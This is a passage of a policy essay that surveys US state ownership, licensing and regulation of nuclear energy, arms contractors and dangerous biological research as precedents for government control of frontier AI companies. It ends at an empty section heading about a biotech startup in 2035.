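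### The monopoly of 1946

The Army built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program in which private firms and universities ran government laboratories and factories. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, transferred all of it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also settled what private parties could do at each stage between the mine and the bomb:

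- **Ore.** Mines could stay in private hands. But nobody could sell or move uranium out of the ground in any quantity without a licence, and the Commission could buy it at guaranteed prices or requisition it.
- **Fissile material.** This is the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. All of it belonged to the Commission, including any that somebody made later. A hospital or laboratory could hold some with permission but could never own it.
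- **Plants.** The Commission was the sole owner of every plant that produced fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.
- **Weapons.** Nobody could make one without the Commission's authorization, and the Commission needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year.
- **Civilian uses.** These needed a licence, which the Commission couldn't issue until it had reported on the use to Congress and waited through 90 days of session.

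The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material, and it barred new ones. It promised just compensation to the patent holders and to anyone who had owned fissile material.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nationalized very little. It mostly kept private owners out of a business they hadn't yet entered. Some patents changed hands, but the government already owned the large plants. They passed from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, along with thousands of soldiers, officials and contractor employees, according to the Nuclear Museum.

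### Secret from the moment of creation

Owning a plant doesn't stop people from describing how it works, so the Act created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. Specialists call Restricted Data "born classified" because it is secret as soon as it exists, while ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it.

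Restricted Data doesn't have to come from the government. The history *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that a private person could produce it and then lack the clearance to keep it. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

The Commission mostly got what it wanted by asking. In March 1950 it requested cuts to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies had permits from the Commission for private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. The Commission asked them to stop and all four did, so it ended the work without buying or seizing anything.

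The government has gone to court only once to keep a private party's ideas about nuclear weapons secret. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, which held up the article for about six months. Then a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. The appeals court never ruled, so the courts have not settled whether Congress can make a citizen's own ideas secret.

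### Owned by the state, run by a contractor

The Commission kept the Manhattan Project's way of running things. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state owns the land, buildings, equipment and product, and it pays a company or university to manage the place. The federal government has owned these three laboratories throughout, but has changed the managers:

| Laboratory | Main work | Manager in the 1950s | Manager in 2025 |
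|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Warhead design | University of California | Triad, formed by Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California |
| Sandia | Non-nuclear parts of warheads | A subsidiary of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm | A subsidiary of Honeywell |
| Oak Ridge | Reactors, isotopes and general science | Union Carbide | A partnership of Battelle and the University of Tennessee |

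The contractor hires the scientists and runs the laboratory day to day. The government decides what the laboratory works on, reimburses the contractor's costs and usually adds a fee. Some early contractors wanted no profit from bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus one dollar, and AT&T managed Sandia for more than forty years without a fee.

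The 1946 Act required contractors that produced fissile material to accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's security rules, and it barred them from subcontracting without permission. The FBI also had to investigate any employee who would see Restricted Data. The government made the final decision on anything the contract didn't cover, because it owned the laboratory and could hire another manager. In 2006, after a series of security and accounting lapses at Los Alamos, it replaced the University of California as sole manager with a new partnership, and most of the scientists kept their jobs.

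The government reimburses most of the contractors' costs and indemnifies them against claims by the public after a nuclear accident. Contractors mainly risk losing their fee or the next contract and, since 1988, being fined for breaking nuclear safety rules. In return, the government gets staff who can earn more than the federal pay scale allows because they aren't federal employees. This avoids one of the difficulties of nationalizing an AI company outright.

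### Licences in place of ownership

The monopoly began to loosen in 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August, and *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry on the two laws, argues that extreme secrecy was obsolete after that. American manufacturers wanted to build reactors for electricity, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries.

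The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own power reactors under licence, but the Atomic Energy Commission still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel, and the leasing ended in the early 1970s. The government kept ownership of the weapons program throughout.

A licensed utility owns its plant, keeps its revenue and chooses its managers, but it needs federal approval to build a reactor, start it up and make changes that significantly affect safety. Each person who operates the controls needs a separate licence. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Regulation moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which since the late 1970s has stationed resident inspectors at the plants, normally at least two per site. The utility still runs the reactor,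 but the inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant and read almost any document.

A regulator that can only forbid activities may still influence who manages a company. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant didn't restart for two years, and by then the company had replaced its top executives. But the government didn't appoint their successors, and the company's shareholders kept the plant.

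Licensing didn't solve the problem of liability. A reactor accident could cost far more than any utility could pay, and in the 1950s insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per plant. Manufacturers and utilities wouldn't go ahead with reactors on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government indemnity and capped the industry's total liability for one accident at $560 million. The companies now fund the cover themselves. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor operator in the country would pay into a shared pool. That brings the cap to about $16 billion. If the damage were greater, Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

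Private reactors therefore depended on a liability cap as well as a licence. The state let owners keep the profits of ordinary operation but took on part of the risk of a catastrophe. Because liability is capped, victims could still bear some of that risk.

### The enrichment company that came back for help

Uranium enrichment, the step closest to making a bomb, remained under state ownership longest. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5%, and bombs need much higher enrichment. But a plant that can make reactor fuel can in principle make bomb material. The Atomic Energy Commission built three enormous enrichment plants for weapons and submarines, then also sold fuel to civilian reactors.

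Wald's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* describes the failures of the American uranium enrichment program. The program stopped offering fuel to allies' reactors because it feared it couldn't meet demand. European countries then built their own centrifuges, which use about 90% less electricity than the American plants did. In 1990 consultants told the government that its contractors had no reason to improve, since their contracts repaid all their costs. Congress turned the business into a government corporation, USEC, and the government sold it to investors on July 28, 1998. The government received about $3 billion, according to a Federal Register note reproduced in CounselStack's *United States Enrichment Corporation*.

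The government kept the old plants and leased them to the privatized USEC. An executive order printed in the U.S. Code also set up a committee of officials to monitor the company.

USEC failed to develop either laser or centrifuge enrichment. It earned part of its income by reselling diluted uranium from Soviet warheads, under a deal between Washington and Moscow that ended in 2013. In 2012 the Energy Department agreed to provide up to $280 million for USEC's unfinished centrifuge plant. Guinn (2012) reports in *USEC saved from bankruptcy* that the department was to take ownership of the plant and return it if the company met certain targets. Despite the aid, USEC shut its last enrichment plant in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, unable to repay $530 million of debt, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The company now operates as Centrus Energy.

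The government couldn't let USEC disappear. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, the department and USEC made 23 transactions after the sale, six of them for national security. The department thought only USEC could supply the enriched uranium needed to make tritium, a gas that boosts the power of warheads. Wald reports that Congress has since allocated $2.72 billion to rebuild domestic enrichment.

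Wald concludes that private ownership alone didn't work, and notes that USEC's main Western rivals have state owners. The French government owns Orano, and the British and Dutch governments own two-thirds of Urenco, with German utilities owning the rest. Wald's case against privatization is only partly convincing, because investors bought a business whose plants were already obsolete and whose foreign customers had left. But the sale didn't end the government's responsibility. The government gave up the profits in 1998, and within fifteen years it was paying to preserve the country's enrichment capability.

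### Guns, bombers and explosives

The government has also owned many conventional arms plants. During the Second World War it paid for roughly two-thirds of the new factories American industry needed, because companies didn't want to be left with bomber plants when peace came. A federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, typically financed a factory, kept ownership of it and leased it to a manufacturer. Ford ran the Willow Run plant in Michigan this way and built more than 8,000 bombers there.

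After the war the government sold most of these factories, often cheaply and often to the companies that had been running them. It sold the ones that peacetime industry could use, including aluminum plants that went to Reynolds and Kaiser so that Alcoa would have competitors. It kept the nuclear plants and several explosives plants, since it was nearly the only customer for what they made. The Army still owns the Holston plant in Tennessee, where a contractor makes military explosives.

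Seizures of arms makers have been short. In September 1918 the War Department took over Smith & Wesson's factory in Springfield, Massachusetts, after the company refused to obey a wartime labor board's order to stop making workers promise not to join a union. The government ran the plant until the war ended and then gave it back. It had wanted to get revolvers without a strike, and it didn't need to own the company to do that.

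### What a private arms maker may not do

American defense contractors have private owners, but the government controls them in ways that would surprise most other businesses.

*Clearances.* A company that handles classified work needs a facility clearance, and its most senior managers need personal ones.

A foreign parent can own an American company cleared for classified work only if it gives up some of an owner's usual powers. Under the strictest arrangements, government-approved American citizens vote the parent's shares on nearly everything. The parent still collects the profit and can vote on a few matters, such as selling the business.

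On large contracts without real competition, the company must show the government its costs, and Defense Department auditors can examine its books. The law caps the fee at 15% of the estimated cost on research contracts that repay the company's costs, and at 10% on most other contracts that repay costs.

Arms makers need a licence from the State Department to sell weapons abroad or share the designs with foreigners. They have to register with the department even if they export nothing.

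Having one main buyer constrains arms makers more than any rule does. A company that makes submarines or strategic bombers can't take its business elsewhere. The Defense Department also influences which contractors may merge. It reported in 2022 that mergers had reduced its main aerospace and defense contractors from 51 in the 1990s to five.

In a 1969 article for the *New York Times*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called for nationalizing large, specialized arms contractors, which *Time*'s *The Troubled Blue Yonder* quotes him as saying "are really public firms". Under his proposal, once a company depended on government business beyond a certain level, the government would give its shareholders US bonds in exchange for their shares. The *Time* article finds some logic in this, since a state-owned company could keep its skilled teams together when orders were slow, but says that takeovers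 appealed to few Americans.

The lack of competition strengthens Galbraith's case. *Are defense firms really public firms?* (2018), a post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, includes the observation that there is little competition in the usual sense when only two firms make a kind of equipment. Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman revived Galbraith's idea in 2005, as Stanton describes in *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry*.

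In a later post, Acquisition Talk replies that Galbraith was wrong about where new technology comes from. He believed that only very large corporations had enough capital to build it, so nobody could displace them. SpaceX, which began as a startup in 2002 and now launches many of the Pentagon's satellites, is good evidence against him. Wald, who wants the state back in enrichment, counts rocket launches among the privatizations that worked. If the government had bought the established rocket makers in 1969, it would have had an incentive to protect them from a newcomer.

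Galbraith also underestimated how much control and risk the owners of arms makers kept. In 2019 Boeing decided not to bid to build the Air Force's next intercontinental missile, and the Air Force went ahead with Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. Boeing's shareholders also bore a loss of more than $7 billion on a fixed-price contract for refueling aircraft. A manager of a government laboratory can't turn down the government's main program and stay in charge. Boeing and Los Alamos worked for much the same customer, but by the test of who decides matters that no contract covers, only Boeing was private.

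### The 2026 order on dividends and buybacks

The Trump administration has recently sought control over another of the owners' rights, the right to the profit. Companies return profit to shareholders by paying dividends or by buying back their own shares, which tends to raise the price of the remaining shares. Morningstar estimated that the seven largest American defense contractors spent about $128 billion on buybacks over ten years, according to FlightGlobal's *US defence sector outlook optimistic despite Trump stock-buyback threat*.

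On January 7, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026). Its opening section declares that underperforming contractors may not pay dividends or buy back stock, "effective immediately". The enforcement provisions are more cautious. They direct the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, to take these steps:

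1. He identifies contractors that have paid out money to shareholders while performing badly, investing too little or producing too slowly.
2. He notifies the company, which may get 15 days to offer a remedial plan that its board has approved.
3. If he finds the plan inadequate, he can use whatever powers existing contracts and laws give him, including the Defense Production Act.
4. He puts clauses in future contracts that ban payouts during bad performance, tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production, and let him cap their base salaries.

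The order doesn't define underperformance or set any metrics for it, as the law firm Reed Smith points out. That gives the secretary wide discretion over individual companies. On the day Trump signed the order, he threatened to stop doing business with Raytheon, a missile maker, unless it invested more.

Some evidence suggests the order worked. KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies* reports that Lockheed Martin, RTX (Raytheon's parent), Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics spent 36% less on dividends and buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But the figure comes from the staff of two senators who want to write the order into law, and it covers one quarter. Companies expecting a much larger defense budget might have spent more on factories even without the order.

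The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its 2027 defense bill that would require contractors to submit plans for expanding production and would bar new contracts for companies that pay dividends or buy back stock without a waiver from the secretary, according to Jamison (2026), in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*. The House bill had no such provision. In November, more than three dozen industry associations asked Congress to drop the Senate provision, Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports. Congress was still negotiating the final bill at the end of that month.

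These measures stop short of control, because the companies still choose their products and managers and can refuse contracts that contain the new clauses. But a company that sells mostly to the Pentagon can hardly refuse. An official who can approve one company's investment plan and reject another's has also moved much of the way from setting rules to giving orders.

### Two British purchases

Britain moved from private management back to ownership in 2021, in two cases with quite different causes.

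The Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds British nuclear warheads. The government had always owned its sites. From 2000 a consortium, later made up of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs, owned the operating company and ran the sites under contract, while the Ministry of Defence held a golden share. In January 2020 the National Audit Office reported that a new warhead assembly plant was six years late and would cost £1.8 billion instead of the £734 million originally planned. Under the contract, the government had to pay for most of the overrun.

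In November 2020 the ministry announced that it would end the contract about four years early, and it took over the operating company the following July. It said direct ownership would simplify management of the warhead program and make it more agile. The state already owned the land, the buildings and the warheads, so it had little to buy. The main change was that the ministry now appointed the managers itself.

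Sheffield Forgemasters makes very large steel castings and forgings, including parts for nuclear submarines that no other British firm can produce. It was a private company that couldn't afford to replace its aging equipment. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought it in July 2021 for £2.56 million and said it planned to invest up to £400 million over ten years.

Rules would have done little for Forgemasters, because a government can forbid a company to sell its forge to a foreign buyer, but a ban doesn't pay for a new press. The company was cheap and needed a rescue because private owners could no longer afford to supply what the state needed. USEC had similar troubles, and the state stepped in for the same reason.

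Frontier AI companies aren't in that position now, because investors have offered them enormous sums. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a March preprint, argues that they are financially fragile and that relying on outside capital makes them unreliable suppliers for national security work. Their revenue has risen much faster than Grogan seems to have expected. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If their funding did collapse, a rescue like that of Forgemasters would be a more natural route to state ownership than a seizure.

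### How far does uranium resemble an AI model?

US control of nuclear energy began as state ownership and gave way to licensing wherever civilian customers appeared. Cheng and Katzke expect control of AI to move in the opposite direction, starting with light rules and tightening. The Atomic Energy Act is therefore a poor precedent for regulation growing into nationalization, though people who expect Washington to take over AI companies often point to the nuclear program. The nuclear record doesn't show that they are wrong, because AI starts from private ownership and nuclear energy didn't.

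The Act might still be a model for managing the dangers of AI if AI shared the features of nuclear energy that made a state monopoly workable.

A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, and in 1946 only huge plants could make that much, so whoever owned the plants controlled the weapon. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but thousands of businesses use the same chips for harmless work, and plutonium never had such wide civilian use. The 1946 Act exempted research facilities too small to make a bomb's worth of material, and Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations also exempted small training runs. The nuclear exemption was easier to set because the amount of material in a bomb changes slowly. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so regulators would have to keep lowering their limit.

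The government could own scarce AI infrastructure, such as data centers, without owning AI companies. The administration's 2027 defense budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The government could hire an AI company to run models in its data centers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission hired Union Carbide to run Oak Ridge.

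The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on civilian demand. Nobody had a power reactor in 1946, so no customers lost their supplier when the government took its monopoly. Frontier models already have hundreds of millions of users, and a government that nationalized their makers would have to serve those users or cut them off. American governments have tended to leave businesses with civilian customers in private hands or return them there, as they did with aluminum plants after World War II and with reactors from 1954.

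Model weights are harder to lock up than plutonium because they are a file that can be copied, and Grogan notes that copies can spread around the world within hours. He still expects AI to end up like other strategic technologies, with the state controlling military and intelligence uses without owning the underlying science. One of his own examples is cryptography, which he says spread beyond the reach of regulators after the government tried to control it.

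In this respect, weights are more like the design of a hydrogen bomb than like plutonium. The 1946 Act protected designs with secrecy rules and criminal penalties, which applied to private citizens whether or not the government owned anything they worked on. Congress could write a similar rule for the weights of models above some level of capability. It would bind an American company and its staff from the first day of training, but not a foreign laboratory that trained a comparable model and published its weights.

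## How is dangerous biological research controlled?

Germs are more like model weights than uranium is, because germs can multiply and weights can be copied. Anyone with a live sample and some laboratory skill can grow more, and the owner may never notice a few drops are missing. A government therefore can't control germs just by owning a few large facilities.

The United States has controlled dangerous biological work in three ways. The Army made germ weapons in its own plants until President Richard Nixon gave them up in 1969. The government keeps smallpox in a single federal laboratory, and the only other official stock is in Russia. Rules govern nearly all other work on dangerous germs, which takes place in universities, companies and government laboratories.

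### Weapons the state made and then gave up

In 1943 the Army opened a center for biological weapons at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. Its scientists studied anthrax, botulinum toxin and other agents, and a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, produced them for weapons. Universities and companies did research under contract, but the government owned the weapons and was the only customer, so there was no private industry to nationalize, as with nuclear weapons.

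Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, and ordered the Army to destroy its stocks. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. His advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that American research would show poorer states how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Because the state owned the whole program, Nixon could end it by order, without compensating shareholders. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center that a private contractor ran for the government, while the Army kept a laboratory there for defensive work.

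The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a vaccine maker may still grow anthrax. Since 1990 American law has applied the same ban to private persons, with penalties of up to life in prison.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, a state organization presented as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. State ownership gave the Soviet government complete control over its germ laboratories, which it used to break the treaty.

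### Two stocks of smallpox

The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England. She caught it in 1978 after the virus escaped from a laboratory there. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official repositories. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. The World Health Organization inspects both and reviews their proposed research.

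Since 2004, anyone in the United States who possesses the smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority has faced 25 years to life in prison, regardless of who funds their work.

Confinement has failed in small ways. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a government storage room near Washington, and two held live smallpox virus. A Canadian experiment exposed a bigger weakness. Researchers at the University of Alberta reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they bought by mail for roughly $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine, paid for the work. The genetic sequence of smallpox is also public, so guarding the two freezers isn't enough if a customer can order the DNA fragments needed to rebuild the virus.

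### How the Select Agent Program works

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a nonprofit supplier, which mailed them to him. Owning plague bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required the government to list dangerous germs and toxins and regulate their shipment. The law still didn't require a laboratory to register if it already had anthrax and never sent it anywhere.

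In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the federal rules on shipping dangerous pathogens to cover possessing and using them. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, which would mean the spores came from a laboratory the government already owned. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

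The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates about sixty agents and toxins, including Ebola, plague and ricin. Any university, company or government laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers one of them. Each registration covers particular agents, rooms and people and lasts at most three years. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, as are hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample, provided they report it and soon destroy it or hand it over.

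Each registered laboratory appoints a "responsible official" who answers for its compliance. The laboratory must keep an inventory and have plans for security, safety and emergencies. It also needs approval to ship an agent to another registered laboratory and to run a few kinds of experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

Everyone with access must pass an FBI check. The law excludes several groups:

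- people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- fugitives and unlawful drug users;
- people whom a court has committed to a mental institution;
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces;
- most citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism.

The government can also refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and monitor them afterwards. People who own or control a private company must also pass the FBI check, so the government can in effect veto an owner but can't choose a replacement.

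Inspectors may arrive without notice, enter any site where regulated work takes place and copy its records. They can suspend a registration immediately if safety requires it. The statute sets civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Possessing a listed agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten for a person in one of the excluded groups.

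The program has used these powers against both public and private laboratories. In 2007 the CDC stopped Texas A&M University's work on listed agents after the university had failed to report an infection, and the university later paid $1 million. The federal government has also had to regulate a laboratory it owned. In 2019 the CDC suspended the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick over problems that included its treatment of wastewater.

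These controls are plainly regulation by the test of who decides matters that no rule covers. A registered company still picks its products, keeps its profits, and can destroy its samples and leave the program. The weak point is the list, because a researcher who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous may fall outside the rules until the modified virus matches something on the list.

### Experiments that make germs more dangerous

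H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spreads between humans. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin created two viruses, an altered H5N1 and a hybrid containing one of its genes, that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, funded both projects. People call such work "gain-of-function" research because it gives the virus a new ability. Its defenders argue that it helps scientists recognize dangerous mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could release the virus or that someone could use the published methods to make it.

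In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two flu papers. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for about a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board supported publishing both papers, although it split 12–6 on Fouchier's. They appeared that spring and summer. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later annulled that ruling.

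The US government controlled dangerous biological research mostly through its funding. In 2012 it told agencies to review certain experiments with 15 dangerous agents. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, it paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and it asked privately funded researchers to pause such work too. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing these projects before funding them. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

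On May 5, 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The replacement was more than ten months late. It is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal money for work that passes a two-part test. First, the work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of these outcomes:

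- making a biological agent more harmful;
- helping it defeat immunity or a vaccine;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or more transmissible;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the result must be able to seriously harm society. If a project might meet the definition, a single independent board reviews it before any agency funds it, and the scientists must change the experiment to keep it within the limits. Researchers who find that their work may have exceeded those limits must stop and report it within 24 hours.

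The ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a newsletter essay for a group that campaigns against risky virology. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center, quotes the American professional society for microbiologists as warning that the broad definitions would impede work on future outbreaks. The concern is reasonable, since scientists often adapt a virus to mice to test a vaccine, which changes its host. Whether the policy impedes such work will depend largely on how strictly the board reads the second part of the test.

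### Why rules tied to funding miss private work

The president can use an executive order to tell an agency what conditions to put in its grants, and a university that accepts the money agrees to those conditions. But the president needs a statute to bind a company that takes no grant. Congress has passed one for listed biological agents but none for gain-of-function research in general. According to a footnote in the U.S. Government policy, stopping all such research in the country would take further legislation.

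This boundary became an issue at Boston University in 2022, when its scientists combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. NIH asked why nobody had told it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

The 2026 policy partly closes that gap. An institution that receives federal life-science money must now report risky work that it pays for from other sources. The policy strongly encourages other institutions to adopt similar controls but doesn't require them to, and it warns that neglecting such controls could hurt their chances of future grants and contracts. That warning might worry a drug company that hopes for a Pentagon contract, but it is unlikely to worry a startup funded by venture capital.

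Local governments have sometimes gone further. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made NIH's safety guidelines for genetic engineering binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Biotechnology companies still came, and the city is now one of the industry's main centers worldwide. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards.

### Screening orders for DNA

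Most laboratories order long strands of DNA from a supplier, which builds the sequence they send and ships the result. A careful supplier first compares the order with known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It can then fill the order, ask questions or refuse.

Nucleic acid screening was voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government published guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then told agencies, in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that screened. Trump's May 2025 order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked OSTP whether one existed.

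The new policy came out on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes how it will work once it is fully in force in October 2027:

1. Anyone spending federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
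2. The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. It must also verify the customer and keep records for at least eight years.
3. A benchtop machine, which prints DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.
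4. Suppliers and the operators of screening software report suspicious orders to the authorities.

A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Because compliance is also a condition of payment, the buyer may be sued for defrauding the government.

The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that also sell to buyers the policy covers may well screen everyone, but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. That puts companies that do screen at a disadvantage, which helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also asked for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter. The requirement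 would cost AI companies very little because it would apply to DNA suppliers.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The House has its own bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. Even a complete American law would leave foreign suppliers uncovered, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening abroad by requiring it of suppliers that sell to American customers. That should work, but only on suppliers that want those customers.

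### The vaccine laboratory that Michigan sold

The state of Michigan ran the only laboratory licensed to make anthrax vaccine for Americans. By the late 1990s the Food and Drug Administration had found serious manufacturing problems there, and the state no longer wanted to run it. In September 1998 Michigan sold the laboratory for about $25 million to BioPort, a new private company. The Defense Department had just begun a program to vaccinate all 2.4 million members of the armed forces, and it had no other supplier.

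BioPort soon ran short of cash. In 1999 the Pentagon agreed to pay more than twice as much per dose and advanced the company money. Regulators didn't approve the renovated plant until January 2002, and meanwhile the military had to limit its vaccination program to a small number of troops. In 2001 an expert panel recommended that the Pentagon have a vaccine plant owned by the government and run by a contractor. The military instead kept buying from BioPort, which later became Emergent BioSolutions.

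The sale went much like the privatization of uranium enrichment that same summer. In both cases, a public body sold the only domestic source of something the military needed, and the federal government then paid to keep the private owner going. BioPort's owners faced little competition and had a customer that couldn't buy elsewhere. But public ownership hadn't solved the problem either, since the laboratory was already failing inspections when Michigan owned it.

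### Cipro and the government's right to use a patent

The anthrax letters of 2001 created sudden demand for ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that the German company Bayer sold as Cipro. Bayer's American patent ran until 2003, but other manufacturers could make the drug, and Senator Charles Schumer urged the government to buy from them. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, at first doubted that he had the authority to do so, but he later warned Bayer that he would buy from its competitors if the price didn't fall. On October 24 Bayer agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from $1.77.

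The legal basis for the threat was a statute from 1910, now 28 U.S.C. 1498. The government, or a contractor acting with its authorization or consent, may use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can't get a court order to stop the use. It can only sue the United States, not the contractor, in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", which usually means a royalty. The owner keeps the patent and can still enforce it against everyone else.

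Congress strengthened the law in 1918, when Navy contractors feared that patent suits would stop them from building what the war required. The Pentagon later relied on it to buy cheap antibiotics from Italian companies that had no licence from the American patent holders.

The statute therefore gives the government a compulsory licence but not ownership. It doesn't make the patent holder produce anything, explain its methods or hand over its stock. Thompson's threat was credible because other companies already knew how to make the drug. The statute would be far less useful against a frontier AI company, whose most valuable assets are secret weights and know-how rather than patents.

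### A biotech startup in 2035

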